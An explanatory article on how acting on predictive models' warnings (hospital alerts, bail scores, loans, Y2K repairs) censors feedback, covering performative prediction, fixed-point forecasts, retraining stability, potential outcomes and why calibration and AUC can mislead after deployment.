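# When acting on an AI's advice hides whether the advice was right

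## What disappears when someone acts on a warning?

A predictive model estimates the chance that an event will happen, usually from data on past cases. Hospitals run models that warn of sepsis, judges consult risk scores before releasing a defendant, and banks score loan applicants. To test such a model, people compare its predictions with what happened, the *ground truth*. This works for a weather forecast because the forecast doesn't affect the rain. It fails when people act on a prediction, because their action can change the outcome or prevent anyone from seeing it. *Censored feedback* is feedback that is missing or altered for this reason, and it misleads the people who measure a model, retrain it or oversee its use. Theory on *performative prediction*, which is prediction that influences the outcome it predicts, covers part of the problem.

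Suppose a hospital model flags 1,000 patients and gives each of them a 40% chance of a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Staff treat all 1,000, and 100 of them (10%) have such a drop. The hospital wants to know whether the model exaggerated the risk, but at least three different situations would produce these same results.

| Risk without treatment | What the treatment does | Events if nobody had treated | Events recorded |
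|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Prevents three quarters of events | 400 | 100 |
| 10% | Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | Doubles the risk | 50 | 100 |

If the true risk without treatment was 40%, the model was right and the treatment spared 300 people. If it was 10%, the model overstated the danger fourfold and staff gave 1,000 useless treatments. If it was 5%, the treatment caused half of the recorded events. Any true risk from 0% to 100% is consistent with the record, given a matching treatment effect. A million treated patients with 100,000 events would leave the range just as wide, because nobody went untreated.

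### Potential outcomes and the two questions

Statisticians describe the missing information in terms of *potential outcomes*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to automated decisions. Each patient has an outcome with treatment, Y(1), and an outcome without it, Y(0), each coded 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The hospital sees only the outcome that matches what staff did, and the other is the *counterfactual outcome*. The average effect of the treatment is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). On this ward the mean of Y(1) is 0.10, but the mean of Y(0) is unknown, so the effect is unknown too. The rows of the table give three of the possible effects, which are −0.30, zero and +0.05. An average effect of zero could mean that the treatment does nothing to anyone, or that it saves 50 patients and harms 50 others.

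Whether the warning was right is a separate question from whether giving it helped. The first depends on the *risk without action*, the chance of the event if nobody responds to the warning and ordinary practice continues. The second depends on the *effect of the advice*, the difference in outcomes between giving people the advice and not giving it.

Both quantities depend on what doctors would have done without the flag, as well as on the treatment. The table assumes that they would have treated none of these patients. Suppose instead that they would have treated a random half anyway, that the untreated risk is 40%, and that treatment prevents three quarters of events. Without the flag, there would have been 200 events among the 500 untreated patients and 50 among the 500 treated ones. The risk without action on the flag is then 25%, and the flag prevented 150 events, although the drug works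 as well as it did before.

A correct warning can also be useless. Liu and colleagues contrast choosing whom to help by how badly people would fare without the intervention with choosing by how much it would change their outcome. The two rules can lead to different choices. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. A high risk of death may well mean that ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, while a patient who has already had a transplant may benefit from it despite a high risk.

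Evidence on hospital alerts often addresses either whether the warnings were right or whether they helped, but not both. Liu and colleagues cite an outside check of the accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. They also cite before-and-after comparisons of a different sepsis system that indicate lower mortality. These comparisons are evidence about whether warnings helped, though weaker evidence than a trial would give.

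### Calibration, AUC and propensity

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 intensive-care patients a 90% chance of dying, about 100 will survive. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* points out that those survivors confirm the model. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases by risk. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random case with the event had a higher score than a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. According to *Prognosis and prognostic research*, the Framingham model of heart-disease risk has an AUC of a little over 0.70 in some populations, which means it ranks a person who will fall ill above one who will not about seven times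 in ten.

Both measures use the recorded outcomes without adjusting for treatment. On the ward, a calibration check compares the predicted risk of 40% with the recorded rate of 10%, a gap of 30 points. If the true risk without treatment was 40%, the treatment produced the entire gap.

*Propensity* is the probability that decision-makers take a given action in a given case. If judges release 80 of every 100 defendants with a certain history, the propensity for release is 0.8. Each flagged patient on the ward had a propensity of 1 for treatment, which violates *positivity*, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each action being compared. Positivity also fails when the law rules an action out. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for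 release before trial. If such defendants are never released, no amount of court data can show how they would behave when free.

### Three ways in which action distorts feedback

Acting on a warning can change the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that forecasts low blood pressure within six hours in ward patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the hospital's data pair a high predicted risk with no event. No data are missing, but someone who checks the model later will find fewer events than it forecast and may conclude that it overestimates risk.

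Acting on a warning can also prevent the outcome from being recorded. A bank that blocks a card payment as suspected fraud never sees whether the cardholder would have disputed it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty from consulting for a company that made very small loans. When loan officers had approved an applicant whom the AI system would have refused, repayment data showed who was right, but when they had refused an applicant whom the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment data. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, where earlier decisions determine which cases have outcomes that can be observed.

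A missing outcome is harder to notice when a defendant is jailed, because the record contains an entry instead of a blank. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020. Among defendants whom judges had denied bail, only 0.01% failed to appear in court, typically because of an escape or a death. The rest appeared because they were in custody, so the figure is no evidence of what they would have done if free. Statistical methods can estimate the missing outcomes, but Steging and Zbiegień stress that all of them rest on assumptions that nobody can verify from the data.

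In other settings, only action reveals the outcome. Police learn whether a driver is carrying an illegal weapon only if an officer searches the car. If a model advises officers whom to search, police will collect evidence about the drivers it flags and almost none about the others. Similarly, *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that some child protection outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only among cases that an agency has chosen to investigate. The agency's decision also affects the child's risk of maltreatment, so one decision can both reveal an outcome and change it.

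Different kinds of distortion hide different mistakes. Jailing a defendant hides a false alarm, because someone who would have come to court cannot be told apart from someone who would have fled. Leaving a car unsearched hides a miss. When a treated patient stays well, it is unclear whether the treatment saved the patient or there was nothing to prevent. Much research sets these complications aside. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with AI support, and 66 of them assumed, among other simplifications, that the decision did not affect the outcome.

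### The preparedness paradox

Single large events raise the same difficulty as the ward. If people prepare well for a disaster and little harm follows, the danger looks smaller than it was and the preparation looks unnecessary. This is called the *preparedness paradox*. The term applies only if the danger was real, and the lack of harm cannot establish whether it was.

The year-2000 bug, or Y2K, is a well-documented case. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900, and forecasters feared failures in banking, power and telecommunications. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s checking and rewriting code. The United States spent about $100 billion, and estimates of worldwide spending run from $300 billion to $500 billion. When the date came, people reported hundreds of faults, most of them short-lived and none seriously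 disruptive. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. The economist John Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

Unlike the ward, Y2K had something close to an untreated group. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country confined its repairs to critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to stay away for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no significant trouble, and neither did the countries of Eastern Europe, which had done even less. The Senate committee found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested four reasons for it:

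- outsiders had poor information about how far other countries depended on computers and how ready they were;
- more repair work took place in the last two months of 1999 than observers realised;
- multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare;
- contingency plans worked better than expected.

The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that suppliers distributed software patches worldwide, so the work of those who prepared also protected those who did not. If so, Italy was not really untreated. Statisticians call this spillover *interference*, and Liu and colleagues list its absence among the standard assumptions behind a causal comparison.

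Quiggin finds these explanations weak. Italy also used computers widely, and on the standard account, the countries that relied most on old mainframe code should have had the worst failures. The idea that countries that started late borrowed American solutions fits badly with the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. And if borrowing did work, Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, could have tried it.

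Some of the evidence does not depend on the quiet outcome, because engineers could examine systems before anyone repaired them. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasts were that 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, medical devices and other equipment) would fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. That is close to a direct measurement of the risk without action, and it supports the sceptics. For software, the article in The Conversation uses the same kind of evidence to argue against the sceptics. It says code reviews and rehearsals showed that the damage would have been much worse without repairs, but it gives no figures.

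In surveys before the date change, over 70% of companies said that they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The faults were evidently real, and most firms could fix them as they arose. Quiggin argues for fixing faults this way, except in a few systems too important to fail. The combined evidence probably supports him on chips and small businesses. The committee could still be right about large payment, payroll and benefit systems, because nobody saw what the unrepaired code would have done.

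Nobody had much reason to find out afterwards whether the Y2K repairs had been worthwhile. Quiggin notes that Australia's official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not try to weigh costs against benefits. He also describes the incentives as lopsided, because anyone who urged a complete repair could credit it if nothing went wrong, while anyone who urged waiting would have taken the blame for a breakdown. In *Y2K*, a retrospective 25 years after the event, Quiggin reports that hardly anyone has changed their mind. The people who did the repairs still consider them a great success, and the sceptics still point out that no serious evaluation took place.

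## Can a prediction be right about a world it changes?

The Y2K warnings were public forecasts, and companies repaired their software because they believed them. Economists had argued about such forecasts since the 1920s. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928), Oskar Morgenstern held that a forecast of the economy causes its own failure if enough people believe it. If an institute predicts a high price for wheat, for instance, farmers who trust the institute plant more, and the price falls. Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014) quotes Morgenstern as saying that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

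The institute could allow for the farmers' reaction and publish a lower price, but the farmers could react to that price too. Morgenstern compared this to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do, and he saw no end to the guessing. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later research, reports that Morgenstern believed this problem affects predictions about society in general and sets them apart from predictions about nature.

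Morgenstern was describing *self-defeating predictions*, whose announcement makes the predicted event less likely. *Self-fulfilling predictions* make the event more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give everyday examples of both. If a traffic service reports that a road is quiet, drivers go there and fill it up. A video site prominently displays the videos it predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them.

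### The fixed-point argument

In 1954 two papers proposed a way for a published forecast to come true even after people have reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or towards the underdog.

Let P be the vote share that a pollster announces for a candidate, and let R(P) be the share she receives after voters hear the announcement. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, and mathematicians call such a value of P a *fixed point*. The gap R(P) − P is zero or positive when P is 0%, because the real share cannot be lower, and zero or negative when P is 100%, because it cannot be higher. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the gap must therefore be zero for some value of P, and a forecast of that value comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point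 theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities.

Without continuity, there may be no correct prediction. Suppose staff on a ward treat every patient whose announced risk is 50% or more, and nobody else. The treatment always works, and every untreated patient has the event. If the same risk is announced for every patient, it will be wrong whatever it is, because nobody has the event when it is 50% or more and everybody does when it is lower. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought these questions into machine learning, gives an abstract version of this example. Cut-offs are common in practice, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that they make the response to a model discontinuous.

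Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R, which depends on how far people will believe the forecast, so each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. He also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension to markets for farm produce, in which a perfect public forecast lets the price settle but an imperfect one keeps it from ever reaching equilibrium. In Palacio-Vera's own model, when people copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible.

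Economists and philosophers still disagree about how often a correct public forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that one may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one exists in most self-defeating cases. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) concludes that prediction is impossible in at least some cases, which is compatible with Grunberg's claim about most of them.

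A forecaster who may randomise doesn't need R to be continuous or known in advance. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) starts from algorithms that keep forecasts calibrated even when an opponent picks the outcomes. The forecaster runs such an algorithm on a series of real cases, observes each outcome after announcing the forecast, and combines the results into one rule that draws its announcements partly at random. Four times as many cases roughly halve the calibration error.

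On the ward with the 50% cut-off, a forecaster can be judged calibrated even though the hospital is in effect handing out treatment by lottery. This happens if the forecaster announces 50% for a random half of the patients and 49% for the rest. The patients given 50% receive treatment and stay well, and all the others have the event. Anyone who groups these forecasts together as "about 50%" will find events in half of the cases and judge the forecasts calibrated.

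### Models that produce their own data

In the papers of 1954, one central forecast affects a whole market or electorate. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and each prediction can change that person's outcome. Perdomo and colleagues use θ (theta) for the list of numbers that determines a model's predictions. The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the population of cases and outcomes that results when people use model θ. For a weather model, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

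The *loss*, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ does on a case z, which consists of a person's features and outcome. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the cases that the model itself gives rise to:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

"Risk" here is the statistical term for average loss, not the chance of the event. Because θ appears twice in the formula, there are two ways to lower the performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them *learning* (fitting the existing data better) and *steering* (shifting the data towards something easier to predict).

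A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would itself produce. A hospital can check for stability by collecting data while its model is in use, fitting a new model and seeing whether the new one does better on that data. It cannot check for optimality this way, because data gathered under one model do not show what would happen under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never give users a reason to doubt the model.

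The basic framework also assumes that a model always leads to the same distribution, no matter when people deploy it. It therefore doesn't cover cases where, for example, nurses gradually stop trusting an alarm.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital announces the same risk, ρ (rho), for every patient in a group. Without a warning, 60% of the patients would have the predicted event. After a warning, staff treat a random share ρ of them, so a higher announced risk leads to more treatment. If the treatment always prevents the event, the chance of the event is 0.6 − 0.6ρ.

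The hospital trains its first model on patients from before the warnings began, and announces a forecast of 0.6. Staff treat 60% of the patients, and the event rate falls to 0.24. The hospital retrains the model on these outcomes and announces 0.24, so staff treat fewer patients and the rate rises to 0.456. The next two rounds give 0.326 and 0.404. The swings shrink each time, and the forecast settles at 0.375. This is the stable forecast because announcing it leads to an event rate of 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.375.

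The most accurate forecast here overstates the danger instead of matching the true chance. If the event has chance p, the expected squared error of a forecast ρ is p(1 − p) + (p − ρ)². The first term measures how unpredictable the event is and peaks at p = 0.5, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. Substituting p = 0.6 − 0.6ρ gives 0.6 − 1.8ρ + 2.2ρ², which is lowest at ρ = 1.8/4.4, or about 0.409. The event then happens only about 35% of the time, so the forecast is about five points too high. A forecaster paid for accuracy would have a reason to exaggerate in this way, because a higher forecast leads to more treatment, which makes the event rarer and so easier to predict.

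| Announced risk | Events per 1,000 patients | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (stable) | 375 | 0.234 |
| 40.9% (lowest error) | 355 | 0.232 |
| 60% (risk without action) | 240 | 0.312 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.000 |

The risk without action is 0.6 throughout, not 0.375 or 0.409. A hospital whose patients had a 37.5% risk and whose treatment did nothing would reach the same stable forecast and event rate. A stable forecast therefore doesn't solve the problem in the first table, where a true danger and a false alarm left the ward with identical totals. In this example, staff choose whom to treat at random, so the hospital could find the true risk by looking only at untreated patients, 60% of whom have the event. Real staff tend to treat the patients who look sickest, so the event rate among the untreated would probably understate the overall risk without treatment.

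Scoring forecasts on accuracy also rewards exaggeration when predictions are self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias grows with the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast, which matches the chance of heads it produces, is 75%. The forecast with the lowest squared error is about 83%, although heads then come up only about 77% of the time.

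### When retraining settles down

Retraining worked in the hospital example because each round cut the distance to the stable forecast to 0.6 of what it had been. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for this, using three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is the *sensitivity*, the most that the distribution of cases and outcomes can shift when the model changes by one unit. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the shift is the change in the event rate.
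- γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If γ is large, the data hold the best model firmly in place.
- β (beta) is the most that the slope of the loss can change when either the model or a case changes by one unit. If β is large, a small shift in the data can pull the best model a long way.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, γ and β are both 2. The hospital's ε is 0.6, so the theorem's bound is 0.6, which matches the factor in the example.

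A stronger reaction can keep the forecasts alternating forever. If the chance of the event were 1 − ρ, then ε would be 1, and a first forecast of 0.6 would lead to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.4 again. A stable forecast of 0.5 exists, but retraining never reaches it. On the ward with the 50% cut-off, where no stable forecast exists, retraining alternates between 0% and 100%. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions is missing, though it does not always fail.

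*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* describes two recent results on these harder cases. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when reactions are too strong for the theorem to apply, finding a stable model can be at least as hard as computing an equilibrium of a general game, which computer scientists regard as intractable. Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by picking at random among the models produced by a learning method whose average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The longer the method runs, the closer this mixture comes to stability, whatever the distribution map.

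Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when reactions are weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. For the hospital, L is 1 and the bound is 0.6. The real gap is 0.034, so the bound is correct but almost uninformative here.

All of this assumes unlimited data. A hospital that updates a risk score already in use has a limited number of new patients, so each new model contains sampling error. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) work out how this error carries over from one model to the next, extending a method for repeated retraining that some of them first published in 2025. If one model overestimates the risk by chance, staff treat more of the next patients, which changes the data for the next model. The variance of each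 new model is therefore its own sampling variance plus a share of the previous model's variance, and that share grows with the strength of the feedback.

In the hospital example, that share is 0.6², or 0.36. With 1,000 patients per round, the usual calculation gives a 95% margin of error of 3.0 percentage points around the forecast. The correct margin after many rounds is about 3.8 points, so an interval with the narrower margin would contain the stable forecast only about 88% of the time.

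Gao and colleagues found errors of similar size in simulations of a loan market, in which higher interest rates drive away the safer borrowers. Under strong feedback, 95% intervals from a single round of training contained the stable model in only 4% of 10,000 runs. After 20 rounds, intervals contained their target in 89% of runs when they ignored the inherited error and in 95% when they included it. Under mild feedback, including the inherited error made almost no difference. Outside a simulation, people rarely know how strong the feedback is. Gao and colleagues estimate it by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and comparing the resulting data, which means exposing real people to each version. The intervals describe the stable model, so data from more patients would make the estimate of the 0.375 more precise but would not help to estimate the 0.6.

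### Which number should the model predict?

Perdomo and colleagues regard stability as desirable because a stable model is calibrated to the outcomes that follow when people act on its predictions. This is a sensible aim for an election forecast, because readers want to know who will win and aren't using the forecast to choose a treatment, as a doctor might.

Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that being right about a world the prediction changes is the wrong aim when predictions decide who gets help. In one of their two cases, from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, a model meant to guide hospital admissions predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. Their risk was lower because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors began to send home everyone with a low predicted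 risk, patients with asthma would lose the care that had made their risk low.

The model was right about the risk to asthmatics if nobody acted on its prediction, because ordinary practice included intensive care for them. The danger is that doctors will take the figure as a reason to stop providing that care.

Building the model's influence into the prediction makes it accurate again but leaves patients worse off. If the hospital sends asthmatics home because their forecast risk is low, many die, and if it gives them intensive care because their forecast risk is high, few do. Only a middling forecast comes true, because it leads to middling care. The worked example has the same flaw, since announcing the stable prediction of 37.5% leads to 375 events, while announcing the untreated risk of 60% leads to 240. A real hospital would also have to count the costs of the extra treatment.

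In Zezulka and Genin's other case, which draws on a system in Austria, caseworkers see each job seeker's predicted risk of long-term unemployment and decide who gets a place in a training programme. Some want to keep the places for people at moderate risk because they think those at high risk won't benefit. People at high risk then go without training and stay unemployed, as predicted. In Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had received the most effective training less often, although they stood to gain the most from it. They estimate that giving these workers priority would narrow the gap between men and women in finding new jobs without raising long-term unemployment overall. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy would have no reason to look for such an alternative, because the predictions of unemployment keep coming true.

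Perdomo's later work supports this criticism by proving that predictions can be perfectly calibrated and stable while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose that whatever risk a forecaster announces comes true. Announcing 50% for everyone is then calibrated, but so is announcing 0%, in which case nobody has the event. He suggests that forecasters might also judge predictions by the outcomes they bring about. Zezulka and Genin object that this turns information into manipulation. They imagine caseworkers who notice that the scores have shifted, suspect a hidden purpose and begin to second-guess the scores. Modellers would also have to settle in advance what counts as a good outcome, which is often what policymakers are debating.

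Their own proposal is to predict both potential outcomes, Y(0) without the intervention and Y(1) with it. "This patient is at high risk" can mean "unless you intervene" or "whatever you do", which call for different decisions. An ordinary model's prediction means "if you proceed as usual", because the model learns from a mixture of treated and untreated cases that reflects past habits. In the worked example, the hospital would announce a risk of 60% without treatment and 0% with it. Both figures remain true however many patients staff decide to treat, so there is no need to find a fixed point.

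This holds only if the announcement leaves the potential outcomes unchanged. Zezulka and Genin mention doctors who grow complacent on hearing that a patient will do well in hospital, and a patient who overhears a bad prognosis and responds less well to treatment. They consider such effects negligible when different people make the decision and provide the care, and when the predictions are kept private or shared with appropriate sensitivity. The assumption is less safe on the many wards where the same doctor reads the score and treats the patient.

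For advice about what to do with a particular person, the pair of potential outcomes is the better target, because the doctor or caseworker needs to compare what would happen under each choice, but it is much harder to estimate. Zezulka and Genin cite Grote and Buchholz as preferring ordinary forecasts for this reason, and reply that newer statistical methods can estimate both outcomes from past records. Those methods need records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They also need positivity, which fails in the pneumonia case if doctors sent every asthmatic to intensive care.

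## Why can a useful warning system look inaccurate and a harmful one accurate?

According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), guidelines for testing medical prediction models concentrate on discrimination and calibration, though researchers check calibration much less often. Both measures can mislead once staff act on the predictions, because a treatment that works can make a good model look poor, and a decision that harms patients can make the model that prompted it look better.

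### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

Suppose the model on the ward from the first example correctly gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of a dangerous drop in blood pressure and another 1,000 a 10% risk. Staff treat only the first group, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the drops that group would have had.

| | Nobody treated | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 1,000 flagged patients | 400 | 100 |
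| Events among 1,000 other patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alerts with no event afterwards | 60% | 90% |
| Share of all events that the model missed | 20% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The treatment prevented events in 300 patients, but the model now looks worse on all three measures in the table: false alerts, missed events and AUC. An alert counts as false if no event follows it, so these 300 patients are counted as false alarms along with the 600 who would have stayed well anyway. The model also appears to miss more, because the 100 events it missed before are now half of all events instead of a fifth. The AUC drops to 0.5, no better than chance, because flagged and unflagged patients now have the same event rate. If the treatment had prevented every event among flagged patients, the AUC would be 0.24, since only patients with low scores would have had events.

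Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show a similar decline for a published model that predicts when patients on general wards will deteriorate. They relabelled some patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated as treated, then deleted some of these patients' adverse outcomes, as if the treatment had worked. In the simulation where nearly all flagged patients received a treatment that nearly always worked, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's scores had not changed. (The match with the ward's 0.24 is a coincidence.) Ansari and Admon first reported this simulation with other colleagues in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025).

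Treatments that only partly succeed also visibly affect how accurate a model appears. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, simulated a model that correctly predicted the risk of untreated patients and tested it on groups in which some patients were treated. They reported the ratio of observed to predicted events, which is 1 for a model that is right on average.

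| Who received treatment | Cut in the odds of the event | Observed ÷ predicted events | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| A random half | 50% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Half, mostly those at higher risk | 50% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Three quarters, mostly those at higher risk | 70% | 0.49 | 0.61 |

In the last row, the model seems to predict twice as many events as occur. Random treatment hardly affects the AUC because it lowers risk across the whole range of scores. A warning system is meant to target treatment at high-risk patients. Targeted treatment also brings the risks of the high-risk and low-risk groups closer together, making patients harder to rank.

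Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital may respond to such figures by updating an effective model or abandoning it. After *recalibration*, which adjusts a model's predictions to match recent event rates, staff on the ward would see a prediction of 10% for the patients whose risk is 40%. Pajouheshnia and colleagues also advise against recalibrating before such a test, because the adjustment removes every gap between predictions and outcomes, whatever its cause, and so can hide real faults in the model. They cite a review of heart-disease models which found that very few validation studies reported what treatment patients received during follow-up.

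Models also lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to whether anyone acts on their warnings, so a fall in apparent accuracy is not evidence of success. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients were getting older, which raised their scores, while anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare were improving. If surgeons also took extra care with high-scoring patients, that would have widened the gap too, but we can't distinguish that effect from general progress using only the totals. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone who had checked only discrimination (how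 well the scores rank patients by risk) would have seen nothing wrong.

The same uncertainty affects the external evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model missed most patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say their argument changes how to interpret that study, since a model can score badly after deployment because it has helped patients. The poor result could reflect such help, rather than a failure to detect sepsis, only if staff acted on the alerts and prompt treatment stopped many patients from ever meeting the definition of sepsis.

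### A harmful decision that improves the AUC

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise it to treat fewer patients because of the side effects, so it decides to reserve radiotherapy for those likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. In the formal version of the example, slow-growing tumours don't respond at all, so the centre now gives radiotherapy only to patients whose tumours don't respond to it.

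Suppose there are 500 patients of each kind, with the following survival figures, which are invented for illustration.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 500 with slow tumours | 350 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Survivors among 500 with fast tumours | 250 (50%) | 150 (30%) |
| All survivors | 600 | 500 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model gives only two different scores, as this one does, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of non-survivors with the lower score. With everyone treated, these shares are 350 out of 600 (58.3%) and 250 out of 400 (62.5%), so the AUC is 0.604. After the change, both are 350 out of 500, so the AUC is 0.70.

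The new policy led to 100 more deaths, which made the model's predictions of who would die more accurate. The policy harmed people who already had the worse prognosis, so their deaths fitted the model's ranking. If the centre had instead treated only the fast-growing tumours, all 600 would have survived with half as many treatments. The AUC would have stayed at 0.60, so it would not have shown that this policy was better.

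A calibration check would have shown a problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. If nothing else had changed, this 20-point gap would be exactly the harm done by withdrawing treatment. But staff who took the gap for a fault in the model would lower the prediction to 30%, which would seem to justify withdrawing treatment even more.

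Doctors do use prognosis to help decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They don't claim that the score has harmed anyone, but its accuracy could not show whether it had, because patients who go without an effective treatment will also do badly.

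### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this kind of harm occurs. In their setting, staff treat every patient whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The outcome may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. The researchers use *self-fulfilling* in an unusual sense, to describe a model and threshold whose AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. They call a model *harmful* to a group if the group's outcomes are worse than under the earlier treatment policy.

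They make these assumptions:

- the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour is growing fast;
- the earlier policy was to treat everyone or to treat no one;
- the new policy treats one of the two groups and not the other;
- the proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

Nothing else may alter outcomes in the meantime, such as a new drug or better nursing.

Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one group. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together. In each of the eight possible cases, someone who knows which group's treatment changed can therefore tell from the change in AUC whether that group now does better or worse.

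| Patients treated under the new policy | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre belongs in the first row, and its model's AUC rose. The ward belongs in the last row, because staff began treating high-risk patients who had previously gone untreated. The ward model's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.50 because the treatment worked. If the treatment had instead doubled the flagged patients' risk to 80%, the AUC would have risen to 0.85. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model like the ward's "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital that trusts the AUC might withdraw it.

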